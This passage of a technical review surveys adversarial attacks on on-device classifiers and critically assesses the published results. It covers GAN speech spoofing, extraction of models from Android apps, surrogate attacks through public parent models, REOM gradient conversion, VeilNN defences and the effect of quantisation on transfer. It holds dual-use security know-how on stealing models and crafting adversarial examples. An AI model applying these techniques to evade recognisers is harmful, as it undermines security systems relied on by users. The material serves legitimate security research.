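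A generator can also create the entire recording. *Attacking Speaker Recognition With Deep Generative Models* (2018) trained a GAN to synthesise speech that a speaker recognition model would attribute to a chosen person. For one target speaker, the model attributed 62% of the samples to that person when the researchers used a standard GAN loss, and 88% when they added a term aimed at the target. It attributed no samples from two other speech generators, WaveNet and SampleRNN, to the target.

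### From single words to sentences

Unlike a keyword spotter, which chooses from a short list of labels, a speech recogniser outputs a sequence of letters or words, so a perturbation that changes one word can easily alter the words around it. *Preventing sensitive-word recognition using self-supervised learning to preserve user-privacy* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2022) trains a generator to remove spoken digits from the transcript while leaving the other words intact. The method is meant to protect people who read out a card number near a voice assistant, but it is still a white-box attack on the recogniser.

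The generator is trained without a discriminator. It minimises a loss that compares the recogniser's output with the original transcript minus the digits. The loss doesn't require the exact timing of each word. The generator's input comes from wav2vec, a network that has learned general features of speech from a large amount of unlabelled audio.

Liu and colleagues tested two recognisers, DeepSpeech2 and a lightweight transformer designed for fast inference. The generator removed 89.4% of digits from DeepSpeech2's transcripts and 87.0% from the transformer's, so the smaller recogniser was about as easy to fool as the larger one. The words "one" and "two", which made up over 70% of the test digits, raised these averages considerably. For the digits from three to nine, the rate was about 77% on DeepSpeech2 and 75% on the transformer. When the generator received an ordinary spectrogram instead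 of wav2vec features, it removed 63.9% of all digits from DeepSpeech2's transcripts and 61.6% from the transformer's.

Both recognisers also lost about 29% of the other words. All of the tests added the perturbation in software. The generator needs the whole utterance, which can last up to 10.2 seconds, before it can produce a perturbation, and by then a nearby voice assistant would already have recorded the card number.

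## How do attackers obtain an on-device model, and can deployment limit the damage?

An attack generator needs a model to train against, and AdvGAN worked better with the target's own weights than with any surrogate. A company that ships its model inside an app or a doorbell gives every customer a copy of the weights, so their secrecy depends on how well the product protects them.

Researchers have mostly tested this on Android, where they can download apps in bulk and inspect them.

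### How many apps protect their models?

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone, of which 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption. They detected encryption by measuring each file's entropy, or how random its bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score almost exactly 8, and most ordinary model files score between 3.5 and 7.5. The search tool missed 30 of 219 apps that the team already knew used machine learning, so the real number of such apps is probably higher.

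Encryption protects the stored file, but an app has to decrypt its model to run it. Sun and colleagues ran protected apps and found 18 different decrypted models in the phone's memory. Many developers buy the same face or document recogniser from a supplier, so these 18 models affect 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. The paper's abstract gives 66%, probably because that figure covers only the apps the team ran. Some developers had encrypted the file several times, or encrypted the code as well, but their models still appeared in memory unencrypted. Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple tools, so they regard the results as a low estimate of what attackers can get.

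*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that automatically writes scripts to reuse an app's model and can bypass licence checks. DeMistify worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7%). An attacker who can run a model this way can query it without limit, even without reading its weights. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation needs little more than this access, provided the model's outputs include scores.

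### Public models as surrogates

Even a protected model may closely resemble a public one, because many developers fine-tune public models. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, keeps most of its layers, and retrains the rest for their own labels.

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 apps from Google Play and extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models from 101 of them. Of these, 182 came unmodified from a Google vision framework. The researchers compared the other 85 with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, scoring similarity as twice the number of layers in the longest matching sequence, divided by the total number of layers in both models. They found that 43 of the 85 (50.6%) were more than 80% similar to a public model, and nearly half of those 43 came from MobileNet. The paper's introduction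 gives the share of similar models as 61.2%, which doesn't match this count.

They then attacked ten of the fine-tuned models, using ten pictures for each and eleven existing attacks, most of which were gradient-based and none of which used a generator. Attacks computed on the public parent model succeeded 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for attacks computed on a randomly chosen public model.

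Both averages may include mistakes the models make without any attack. On a model that recognises Pokémon characters, all eleven attacks from the random model scored exactly 20%. On a skin cancer model, ten of the eleven scored exactly 30%. This would happen if the models already mislabelled two and three of the ten pictures, respectively. These errors would raise both averages about equally, so the gap between them would remain. The gap also fits the finding that attacks from the parent worked best on the models that had kept most of its weights.

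In a follow-up, *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) built a better surrogate. They identified the parent model and estimated how many of its layers the developer had retrained. They then trained a surrogate from the same parent with only two classes, the one they wanted the app to misrecognise and one other. In a laboratory test on a flower classifier, gradient attacks succeeded 14% of the time using the parent alone and 36% using the two-class surrogate. The rate rose to 44% when the second class was the flower that the target model most often confused with the first. Each rate comes from 50 images, so a single image changes it by two percentage points.

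The same team then searched 63,112 apps and found 394 that contained TensorFlow Lite models. Most of these used only Google's framework. Of the 114 others, 53 had fine-tuned a public model, and the attack worked on 38 of those 53 apps (71.7%), or a third of the 114. In three apps that the researchers describe in detail, the attack changed the label of 94% of melanoma pictures, 76% of stop signs and 56% of banknotes. It failed on some apps because the file listing the labels was missing, and on others because the team couldn't find enough pictures for a rare task, such as recognising prostate cancer.

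### From a readable file to a usable gradient

These researchers had the app's own model file, including the model's structure and weights, but still used surrogates because TensorFlow Lite only runs models forwards and doesn't compute gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, showed that this limitation comes mainly from the file format.

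They extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models from apps published in 2021 and 2022. Existing software could convert only 16 of them (6.6%) into a format that permits gradients. Their own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%). It replaces operations that exist only in the mobile format with ordinary ones that do nearly the same thing. For quantisation, REOM keeps the scale s and the zero-point z but leaves out the rounding:

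$$\tilde{q} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x/s + z,\; 0,\; 255\big).$$

Inside the allowed range, this is a straight line with slope 1/s, so a gradient can pass through it. All 18 failures involved custom operations or operations that the software no longer supported.

The converted copy's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's, and usually within half a point, on nine models for which Zhou and colleagues had test images. They then made adversarial examples on each copy and tested them on the original mobile model. For comparison, they attacked through a surrogate built by fine-tuning a similar public model. The table shows the percentage of untargeted 400-step PGD attacks that succeeded, counting only images that the mobile model had labelled correctly.

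| Mobile model | Surrogate, L2 budget 0.01 | REOM copy, L2 budget 0.01 | Surrogate, L2 budget 1.0 | REOM copy, L2 budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 4.6 | 89.0 | 10.2 | 99.7 |
| Plants | 2.6 | 72.3 | 41.4 | 99.9 |
| Insects | 0.6 | 41.8 | 23.9 | 96.3 |
| Skin cancer | 0 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Sign language | 0 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 100 |

The paper's best-known result is that attack success on the ImageNet model rose from 10.23% with the surrogate to 89.03% with the converted copy, even though the copy's perturbation budget was a hundred times smaller (0.01 instead of 1.0). At equal budgets, the increase is even larger, from 4.56% to 89.03% at 0.01 and from 10.23% to 99.65% at 1.0. But the ImageNet model was unusually fragile. At 0.01, success on the other eight models ranged from 0.6% to 72.3%. Results were more consistent at 1.0, where success across all nine models was at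 least 96% with the copy and at most 41% with the surrogate. Targeted attacks at 1.0 succeeded 71.9% to 99.9% of the time with the copy and less than 11% of the time with the surrogate.

The budgets are hard to compare with those in other papers because Zhou and colleagues don't say how they scaled the pixels. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.01 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image would change each value by less than a hundredth of one level. Saving the image in an 8-bit format would erase that change. The scale affects the claim that the perturbations are tiny, but not the copy's relative advantage over the surrogate.

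None of these attacks on app models used a generator. But a converted model supplies the gradient that AdvGAN and the other designs need during training, so an attacker who has one could expect success rates closer to those designs' white-box results. The same risk applies to smaller devices. Huang and Chen note that a microcontroller's program stores the model as a plain array of bytes, from which an attacker can rebuild the TensorFlow Lite file. If the chip prevents an attacker from reading the program, they may still copy its behaviour by querying the model.

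### One exposed copy is enough

App stores usually distribute the same model to every user. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that this undermines the usual tests of defences. Researchers typically assume that the attacker has never seen the defended model and must rely on adversarial examples transferring to it. But an attacker who owns one phone can extract both the model and its defence, gaining white-box knowledge of every phone with the same app. An example that fools the attacker's copy will also fool the others because they are identical.

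The paper calls this a cross-node attack, where a node is one device. In a preliminary experiment on a small fully connected network, Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against both kinds of attacker. All of them helped to some extent when the attacker lacked the model, but only retraining each device's model with different settings helped when the attacker had an identical copy.

Randomness inside the network failed for the same reason as the other defences. A randomised network gives slightly different answers each time, which makes a single attack unreliable. But an attacker with a copy can run it many times, learn its average behaviour, and design an example that usually works. If one attempt fails, the attacker can try again. In the main experiments, a randomised network blocked at most 5.2% of attacks on a single attempt and 0.8% when the attacker had ten attempts.

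Zhang and colleagues also report that adversarial training blocked 0% of cross-device attacks at every strength they tried. This is surprisingly low, because the attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues still classified 45.8% of images correctly when the attacker had its exact weights. Zhang and colleagues also say that adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy on normal images, although it usually does. Both results suggest that the defence may have been weakly trained. The comparison supports the claim that identical copies share their weaknesses, but it isn't good evidence that adversarial training is useless once a model leaks.

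### A different model for every user

VeilNN, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives each user a model that does the same job but has a different structure and different weights. It makes three kinds of change:

1. It adds groups of neurons, which the paper calls cells, whose effects cancel out. Two new neurons might receive the same input and pass on the same value, one with a weight of +0.7 and the other with −0.7. The next layer receives a total of zero from them.
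2. It slightly alters the weights throughout a layer. This also makes the added neurons harder to find, because their effects no longer cancel exactly.
3. It rearranges the layers. It can split one layer into two and join their outputs, merge two unrelated layers, or insert extra layers that together leave the data unchanged.

Only the second change can do much to stop adversarial examples from transferring. Two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same input gradients, whatever their internal structure, and the same examples fool both. Adding cancelling neurons or splitting layers can hide the original model, but it doesn't move the boundaries between labels.

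To alter the weights, VeilNN uses singular value decomposition, which factors a weight matrix into two rotations and a list of stretching factors called singular values. It keeps the rotations and changes each singular value by a small random amount, which differs from user to user. For a single layer, with Σ₁ and Σ₂ holding the singular values in two users' copies, Zhang and colleagues measure how closely the best attack directions agree and use this to bound the success of a transferred attack:

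$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^2)}}, \qquad P_{\text{success}} \le \kappa\cos\theta.$$

The constant κ depends on the task. Suppose a layer originally has two singular values, both equal to 1. One user's copy has 1.1 and 0.9, and another's has 0.9 and 1.1. The cosine is 1.98/2.02, or 0.98, so a 10% change in each value lowers the bound by only 2%. With 50% changes, the cosine would be 0.6. Differences can build up over many layers, but the formula gives little reason to expect strong protection from the small changes that the derivation assumes, so the case for VeilNN depends on its experiments.

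Those experiments used image classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNet and a vision transformer. The researchers made adversarial examples on one altered model and counted how many failed on the others. The average was 49.19%, so about half of the attacks still worked. The paper's abstract says that this covers four types of attack, but the results list five:

| Attack | How it works | Attacks blocked (%) |
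|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one gradient step | 57.71 |
| PGD | repeated gradient steps | 43.74 |
| Carlini–Wagner | gradient optimisation for each image | 48.09 |
| HSJA | queries that need only the output label | 50.75 |
| Ghost | gradients from many variants of a surrogate | 45.65 |

The five values average 49.19%, so the abstract's average is right but its count is wrong. All the attacks were untargeted, and none used a generator. The paper also reports a maximum of 81.19% but doesn't identify in its text which attack or setting produced it. VeilNN blocked fewer attacks as the perturbation budget grew, from 56.92% at the smallest budget to 35.29% at the largest.

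It is unclear how much accuracy the method loses, because the paper gives three different figures for the recommended settings: below 5%, below 2.5%, and 3.29% on average. The last two can hardly both be right. The main text reports no measurements of model size or speed, although the extra neurons and layers take up memory and computing time. That could rule the method out on a microcontroller whose memory the original model already fills.

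VeilNN also depends on the manufacturer keeping the original model secret. Zhang and colleagues found that 45.51% of the examples they made on one user's copy fooled other users' copies, compared with 80.03% of those made on the original. If a developer fine-tunes a public model and leaves most of its weights unchanged, attackers already have access to something close to the original.

An attacker might also approximate the original model by averaging several altered copies, since random changes tend to cancel out. Zhang and colleagues recognise this risk and rearrange the layers partly to make copies harder to compare. In their transfer test, however, attackers hold either one copy or the original. An attacker with ten copies could train a generator against all ten at once to learn perturbations that fool most of them, without reconstructing the original. No published experiment has tested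 VeilNN against this attack.

### Encryption, trusted hardware and retraining

Encryption is the least demanding of the alternatives, and it stops anyone from just copying the file out of an app. On a phone, however, the decrypted model has to sit in memory, and the results of Sun and colleagues show that this limits the protection. A chip can instead keep the model encrypted in memory and decrypt each part as it needs it, which uses extra power. Isakov and colleagues point out that an attacker who monitors the memory connections can still see which addresses the chip reads and when. This reveals where each layer starts and ends, and therefore the architecture, which helps the attacker build a better surrogate. A designer can add fake memory accesses to disguise the pattern, but these take more power and time.

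Trusted hardware offers stronger protection. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of the processor whose memory other software, including the operating system, can't normally read. In *SoK* (2026), Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe systems that run the whole model inside such an environment and others that protect only selected layers or weights. Running the whole model inside usually means losing some of the speed of the phone's graphics processor or neural accelerator. Protecting only selected parts is faster but leaves the rest of the model in ordinary memory. They conclude that existing defences for phones remain partial and have significant drawbacks in security, performance and ease of deployment.

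Isolation doesn't block every leak either. Isakov and colleagues cite an attack in which attackers worked out a model's architecture from the memory accesses of a secure enclave, Intel's version of this technology. They could recover the weights only if the accelerator skipped calculations involving zeros, which made the memory accesses depend on the data. Other researchers have recovered weights by measuring a chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Even perfect isolation lets the device's owner query the model as often as they like.

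Obfuscation makes a model harder to understand but doesn't hide it completely. A developer can rename the model's operations, split it into several files or compile it into the app's code. Zhou and colleagues expect splitting to slow the model down, because the app has to load several files, and renaming to use more memory and time. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker can reuse an obfuscated model without understanding it. Compilation isn't a permanent barrier, since *NeuroDeX* (2025) and several earlier tools are designed to turn compiled models back into readable ones. Huang and Chen suggest encrypting the list of labels, which would have obstructed their own attack because they needed to know what each output meant. Encrypting the labels adds almost no overhead, but a device's owner could probably work out many of them by watching what the app displays.

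Huang and Chen also suggest using several models with different public parents and combining their predictions by vote. This would hinder an attacker who has identified only one parent, but it multiplies the memory and computing time needed. An attacker who extracts the app also gets all the models and can attack them together.

Retraining the model for each device was the only alternative to VeilNN that worked against an attacker with a copy. It blocked 44.29% of attacks at the smallest budget and 29.83% at the largest, which is 12.6 and 5.5 percentage points less than VeilNN. It needs no secret original, but it takes a lot of computing. If training takes one hour on one graphics card, training a separate model for each of a million doorbells would take that card 114 years.

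A manufacturer may not need a million versions. Suppose there are k equally common versions, an attack always works on identical copies, and it works on other versions with probability t. The chance that it works on a randomly chosen device is

$$\frac{1}{k} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)t.$$

With t = 0.6, which is within the range for retrained models, the attack works on 80% of devices if there are two versions, 64% if there are ten, and just over 60% if there are a million. Ten versions provide most of the benefit, and a manufacturer could afford to train and test that many. The calculation assumes the attacker has only one version, but someone who buys several doorbells may obtain most of the ten and can train a generator on all the versions they have.

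## Do attacks still work after the model has been quantised?

An attacker usually computes perturbations on a floating-point network, where gradients are easy to get, but the device often runs an int8 version. If quantisation made these perturbations ineffective, a stolen original or a public parent model would be much less useful as a surrogate, and manufacturers would get a defence from a step they already take. Published results seem to conflict. Quantisation stops some attacks, mainly those that make the smallest possible change to the input or estimate gradients from the model's scores, but others work almost as well on the int8 model as on the original.

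### How rounding changes a perturbation

Quantisation can erase or enlarge the changes an attack makes to a layer's activations, the values it passes to the next layer. Researchers call this quantisation shift. For example, if a layer stores its activations in steps of 0.05, an activation that an attack moves from 1.00 to 1.02 rounds back to 1.00, and that part of the perturbation disappears. If the attack moves it to 1.03, it rounds to 1.05, and the next layer receives a change two-thirds larger than the one the attacker made.

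A network's thousands of activations start at different points within their rounding steps. If the starting points are evenly spread, a push of 0.01 carries one activation in five over a rounding threshold. That one moves by a full step of 0.05 and the other four don't move, so the average change is still 0.01. If the next layer adds up 1,000 activations that the attack has each pushed up by 0.01, the sum rises by 10 without rounding and typically by 9.4 to 10.6 with it, assuming the rounding errors are independent. Rounding therefore adds some noise to a coordinated push but doesn't cancel it. An attack that has moved an image well past the boundary between two labels can still work despite this noise, but one that stopped just over the boundary may fail.

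Rounding the weights can also change the direction in which an attacker should perturb the input. A linear model with weights 0.12 and 0.09 has the gradient (0.12, 0.09). Rounding to multiples of 0.2 changes the weights to 0.2 and 0, which turns the gradient by about 37 degrees. A perturbation along the old gradient then has 80% of the effect of the best perturbation of the same L2 size. Rounding to multiples of 0.002 leaves both weights, and therefore the gradient, unchanged.

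This effect is called gradient misalignment. Researchers measure it by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The toy example suggests that misalignment should be severe in one- or two-bit networks and mild in int8 networks.

### Why flat steps mislead an attack

Some attacks that see only the model's scores estimate its gradient by making small changes to the input. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) does this for one pixel at a time. It moves the pixel up and down by a small amount h and calculates

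$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}.$$

For the single activation above, with h = 0.0001, this formula gives a slope of 0 at 1.00, because both values round to 1.00. At 1.025, the threshold between two steps, the values round to 1.05 and 1.00, and the formula gives 250. Without rounding, the slope is 1 everywhere. ZOO's estimate is therefore either zero or far too large. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the search fails although the model may be just as easy to fool.

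An attacker who has the weights can get gradients despite the rounding by using the straight-through estimator, which rounds values as usual when the network computes its answer but treats rounding as having slope 1 when computing the gradient. The conversion tool by Zhou and colleagues relies on a similar approximation when it leaves the rounding out of an app's model.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, showed that a failed search for adversarial examples can be misleading. They trained networks of one to four bits, much coarser than int8, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They quantised only the weights in some networks, and both the weights and activations in others.

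On CIFAR-10, ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% on the floating-point network and on every network with only its weights quantised. When the activations were quantised too, accuracy under ZOO stayed between 56% and 83%. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, using the straight-through estimator, reduced accuracy on the same networks to between 5% and 11%. SPSA, which also needs only scores and changes all the pixels at once to estimate a slope, reduced accuracy to 0% on the two-, three- and four-bit networks and to 16% on the one-bit network.

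The one-bit network kept 66% accuracy against the basic iterative method, a gradient attack much like PGD without the random start, compared with 7% for the floating-point network. But it kept only 11% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. It was also less accurate than the floating-point network on unaltered images, at 79% compared with 89%.

Attacks were less effective when Bernhard and colleagues made the adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another with a different bit width. FGSM, the iterative method and SPSA all transferred poorly. Carlini–Wagner examples transferred better when κ, which sets how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others, was between 5 and 25, but this also made the perturbations larger. Gradients from networks with different bit widths were nearly at right angles to each other, which fits the explanation that misaligned gradients hinder transfer.

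Bernhard and colleagues used this weakness to build a defence from five networks, one in floating point and four quantised, which gives an answer only when enough of them agree. On CIFAR-10, where four had to agree, it answered for 87% of unaltered images. Iterative attacks computed on the floating-point network still made it give a wrong answer 56% of the time. On SVHN, where all five had to agree, these attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements it.

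### Moving examples from float to int8

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested models that are closer to current products. They used small networks built to a standard benchmark for microcontrollers and, after training, quantised them to 16 or 8 bits. One network classified CIFAR-10 images, one detected whether a person was in the picture (the Visual Wake Words task), and one identified coffee plant diseases. The experiments ran on two identical microcontroller boards, with digital images as input.

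For the transfer test, Costa and Pinto made untargeted adversarial examples on the floating-point network, rounded them to the target's number format, and gave them to the quantised versions. They tried to choose settings that pushed the floating-point network's accuracy below chance, but several attacks never did. Most of the attacks had full access to the floating-point network, but ZOO and Square used only its scores, and Boundary and GeoDA used only its labels.

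The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, for the floating-point, 16-bit and 8-bit networks, in that order. A low number means the attack worked. Without an attack, the 8-bit networks scored 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 91.0% on Visual Wake Words and 97.0% on the coffee images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Visual Wake Words | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6 / 46.1 / 78.4 | 7.5 / 49.9 / 69.9 | 2.3 / 8.0 / 40.6 |
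| JSMA | 0 / 22.4 / 34.0 | 0 / 39.0 / 49.4 | 0 / 26.0 / 28.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0 / 34.2 / 75.7 | 0.1 / 32.3 / 50.5 | 0 / 7.4 / 46.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0 / 0.3 / 5.6 | 0 / 1.7 / 3.3 | 0 / 0.8 / 3.3 |
| EAD | 0 / 36.7 / 68.7 | 0 / 35.8 / 52.9 | 0 / 9.1 / 27.2 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 / 8.0 / 9.8 | 1.3 / 1.8 / 2.2 | 6.0 / 6.0 / 9.5 |
| ZOO | 24.7 / 31.3 / 39.6 | 54.0 / 61.0 / 64.0 | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0 |
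| Square, L2 | 47.3 / 51.5 / 56.3 | 45.3 / 48.5 / 51.7 | 34.1 / 36.5 / 38.9 |
| Square, L-infinity | 6.1 / 37.4 / 29.9 | 37.6 / 63.2 / 67.7 | 59.4 / 68.7 / 59.9 |
| Boundary | 7.7 / 63.1 / 69.7 | 91.3 / 91.0 / 91.0 | 2.2 / 55.1 / 43.8 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 / 66.3 / 66.2 | 91.3 / 91.0 / 91.0 | 0.1 / 47.7 / 45.2 |

Some attacks still work after quantisation. In Costa and Pinto's tests, AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that includes two self-adjusting versions of PGD, left every 8-bit network with less than 10% accuracy, as did the L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 87.5% to 78.4%. Costa and Pinto conclude that adversarial examples generally transfer poorly to quantised networks, which fits the DeepFool result but not the other two.

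The size of the perturbations explains much of this difference. DeepFool, EAD and the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner all search for the smallest change that fools the model. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as the reported distances suggest, these attacks changed the altered values in a CIFAR-10 image by an average of only 0.16 to 0.27 of an 8-bit level. The average was about 0.8 of a level for AutoAttack and 1.1 levels for the L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner. Changes of a quarter of a level mostly vanish when the image is rounded to whole levels, as it would be in any 8-bit image file.

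The 16-bit network got 46.1% of the DeepFool images right, compared with 6.6% for the original network, even though 16-bit rounding is much too fine to erase a pixel change of a quarter of a level. Erased changes therefore can't be the whole explanation. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie very close to the decision boundary, and a network with slightly different weights may put them back on the correct side.

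Costa and Pinto tested PGD separately, at a range of perturbation sizes. As the perturbation grew, the floating-point and 16-bit networks lost accuracy at the same rate on CIFAR-10 and the coffee images. The 8-bit network kept its accuracy up to a threshold, then lost it in jumps, as expected if rounding removes small changes and enlarges bigger ones. PGD transferred much better on Visual Wake Words.

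Their evidence for gradient misalignment is less convincing. They converted the quantised networks back to floating point and compared their gradients with those of the original networks. The cosine similarity was 0.99 for the coffee networks but 0.00 for the other two tasks, at both 16 and 8 bits. A 16-bit network has nearly the same weights as the original, so a similarity of zero would be surprising. PGD, which follows the original network's gradient, also worked equally well on the original and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks, which would be very hard to explain if their gradients had nothing in common. The zeros may therefore reflect a problem with the measurement.

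### Direct attacks on an int8 network

Costa and Pinto found better evidence of gradient masking when they attacked the quantised networks directly, using only the networks' scores or labels. ZOO had no effect on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy stayed at 87.5%, but images that ZOO had made on the floating-point network reduced it to 39.6%. The L-infinity version of Square reduced accuracy to 82.3% directly and to 29.9% by transfer. An attack with access to the target should do better than one transferred from a related network, so when it does much worse, its search has probably failed.

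When gradients were estimated by making small changes to the inputs, about 70% of the estimates were exactly zero for the floating-point network, 73% for the 16-bit network and 88% for the 8-bit one.

Square tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the model's error, without estimating a gradient. Rounding can still make it discard useful changes, because an 8-bit output has at most 256 possible values. If a change lowers the true label's probability only slightly, the reported score may stay the same, and Square then discards the change.

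Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels reduced accuracy to low levels but needed larger perturbations. One of these, the Boundary attack, starts with a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to the original. It reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.5%, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.38, compared with 0.19 on the floating-point network. Costa and Pinto infer that quantisation moves the decision boundary further from the images.

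Their transfer results contradict this, at least for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack images made on the floating-point network had an average L2 size of only 0.17 and reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. So for most images, there was a perturbation about an eighth as large as Boundary's that fooled the 8-bit network, but Boundary didn't find it. On Visual Wake Words, Boundary and GeoDA failed even on the floating-point network, so those results are not evidence about the effect of quantisation.

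### Training a surrogate on the device's own answers

*Breaking TinyML* is usually read as evidence against quantisation as a protection. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, assumed that the attacker doesn't have the weights or the original network and sees only labels. They attacked two networks from the same microcontroller benchmark, one for CIFAR-10 and one for Visual Wake Words. The attack has three steps:

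1. The attacker sends 50,000 unlabelled images to the target and records its answers. The images come from the dataset that the target was trained on.
2. A larger floating-point network, pre-trained on ImageNet, trains on these images and answers for ten passes over the data. It becomes the surrogate.
3. The attacker computes FGSM or PGD perturbations on the surrogate, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and sends the altered images to the target.

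The surrogates agreed with the int8 target on 82.7% to 83.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 79.4% to 82.1% of Visual Wake Words images. Huckelberry and colleagues then tested the attack on 1,000 images per task, against both the int8 network and its floating-point version. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Target | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | int8 | 85.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
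| CIFAR-10 | floating point | 84.8 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Visual Wake Words | int8 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| Visual Wake Words | floating point | 86.5 | 75.5 | 74.4 |

PGD reduced the int8 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47.3 percentage points. Huckelberry and colleagues compare this with a 19.7-point drop for the best score-based attack, a figure they took from Costa and Pinto's direct test of Square with an L2 limit. The largest single change to those images was 0.22, about seven times 8/255. The L-infinity version of Square reduced accuracy by 5.2 points, but its largest change was only 0.01, about a third of 8/255. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the surrogate and how much from the perturbation budget.

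Huckelberry and colleagues also claim that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their own results suggest otherwise, since PGD reduced the floating-point network's accuracy by almost as much, 44.6 points. They base the claim on other attacks doing much better than theirs on floating-point networks but worse on int8. A simpler explanation is that quantisation disrupts direct attacks that rely on scores and barely affects an attack computed elsewhere.

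The attack did much worse on Visual Wake Words, where FGSM reduced the int8 network's accuracy by 12.7 points and PGD by 10.4. A weak surrogate seems a more likely cause than the one Huckelberry and colleagues suggest, which is that a two-class task has a simpler boundary that is harder to cross. The surrogates scored only about 70% to 72% on this task, compared with 85.6% for the target, and were trained on half as many images as the target's full training set contains. The task itself does not seem hard to attack, because Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack images, made on the floating-point original, reduced an int8 network's accuracy on it to 2.2% with a much smaller perturbation.

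### What ran on the boards

Huckelberry and colleagues describe a setup in which a microcontroller replaces the camera, so no camera photographed an altered image. The microcontroller sends images to the board running the target and reads the predicted label from an output pin. They say they used this setup both to query the target and to test the adversarial examples, but they report accuracy only once per network, not separately for each board.

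Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three boards and multiplied the average time per query by the number of queries each attack needs. Building a CIFAR-10 surrogate would take about half an hour on the fastest board and 3.4 hours on the slowest. Attacking 1,000 images with the L-infinity version of Square would take 9.3 hours on the fastest board and 67.8 hours on the slowest.

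Those times imply roughly a million queries for Square, or 1,000 per image. The surrogate needs 50,000 queries however many images the attacker alters, so it needs fewer than Square for more than about 50 images. An attacker altering only one or two images would need less time with Square, if the device reveals its scores and the attack works. The surrogate needs only labels, which are much easier to get from a finished product.

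### Why the results seem to disagree

Costa and Pinto transferred examples from the target's floating-point original, while Huckelberry and colleagues used a surrogate trained on 50,000 of the target's answers. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack examples from the original left Costa and Pinto's int8 network with 9.8% accuracy, while PGD examples from the surrogate left Huckelberry and colleagues' int8 network with 38.0%. The attack from the original also used a much smaller perturbation. The two int8 networks weren't identical, but having the original weights appears to help an attacker more than training a surrogate, even though the surrogate learns from the int8 network's own decisions.

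The choice of attack matters more than the source network. Costa and Pinto used the same floating-point network as the source for every row of their CIFAR-10 results, but the 8-bit network's accuracy still ranged from 5.6% to 78.4%. Attacks that stopped at the smallest successful change transferred badly, while AutoAttack, which changes many pixels together, transferred well. Huckelberry and colleagues used only attacks that push almost every pixel towards the limit of eight levels, so rounding the image to whole levels removes little of the perturbation.

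Number format also matters when comparing either study with Bernhard and colleagues, who trained networks of one to four bits with rounding applied during training. These older results therefore can't be applied directly to int8 networks quantised after training. An experiment to isolate the effect of the source model would use the same PGD attack and budget to make adversarial examples on both the floating-point original and a label-trained surrogate, then test both sets against one int8 network.

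### Surrogates with several bit widths

An attacker who doesn't know the target's bit width can use a quantised surrogate. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared floating-point and 2-bit surrogates on ImageNet, using a momentum-based gradient attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which are 18- and 34-layer networks from the same family. The table shows untargeted success rates (%) at selected bit widths.

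| Surrogate | ResNet-18, 32-bit | ResNet-18, 8-bit | ResNet-18, 2-bit | ResNet-34, 32-bit | ResNet-34, 8-bit | ResNet-34, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0 | 99.0 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8 | 92.1 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 89.2 |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 89.7 | 88.3 | 80.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 100.0 |

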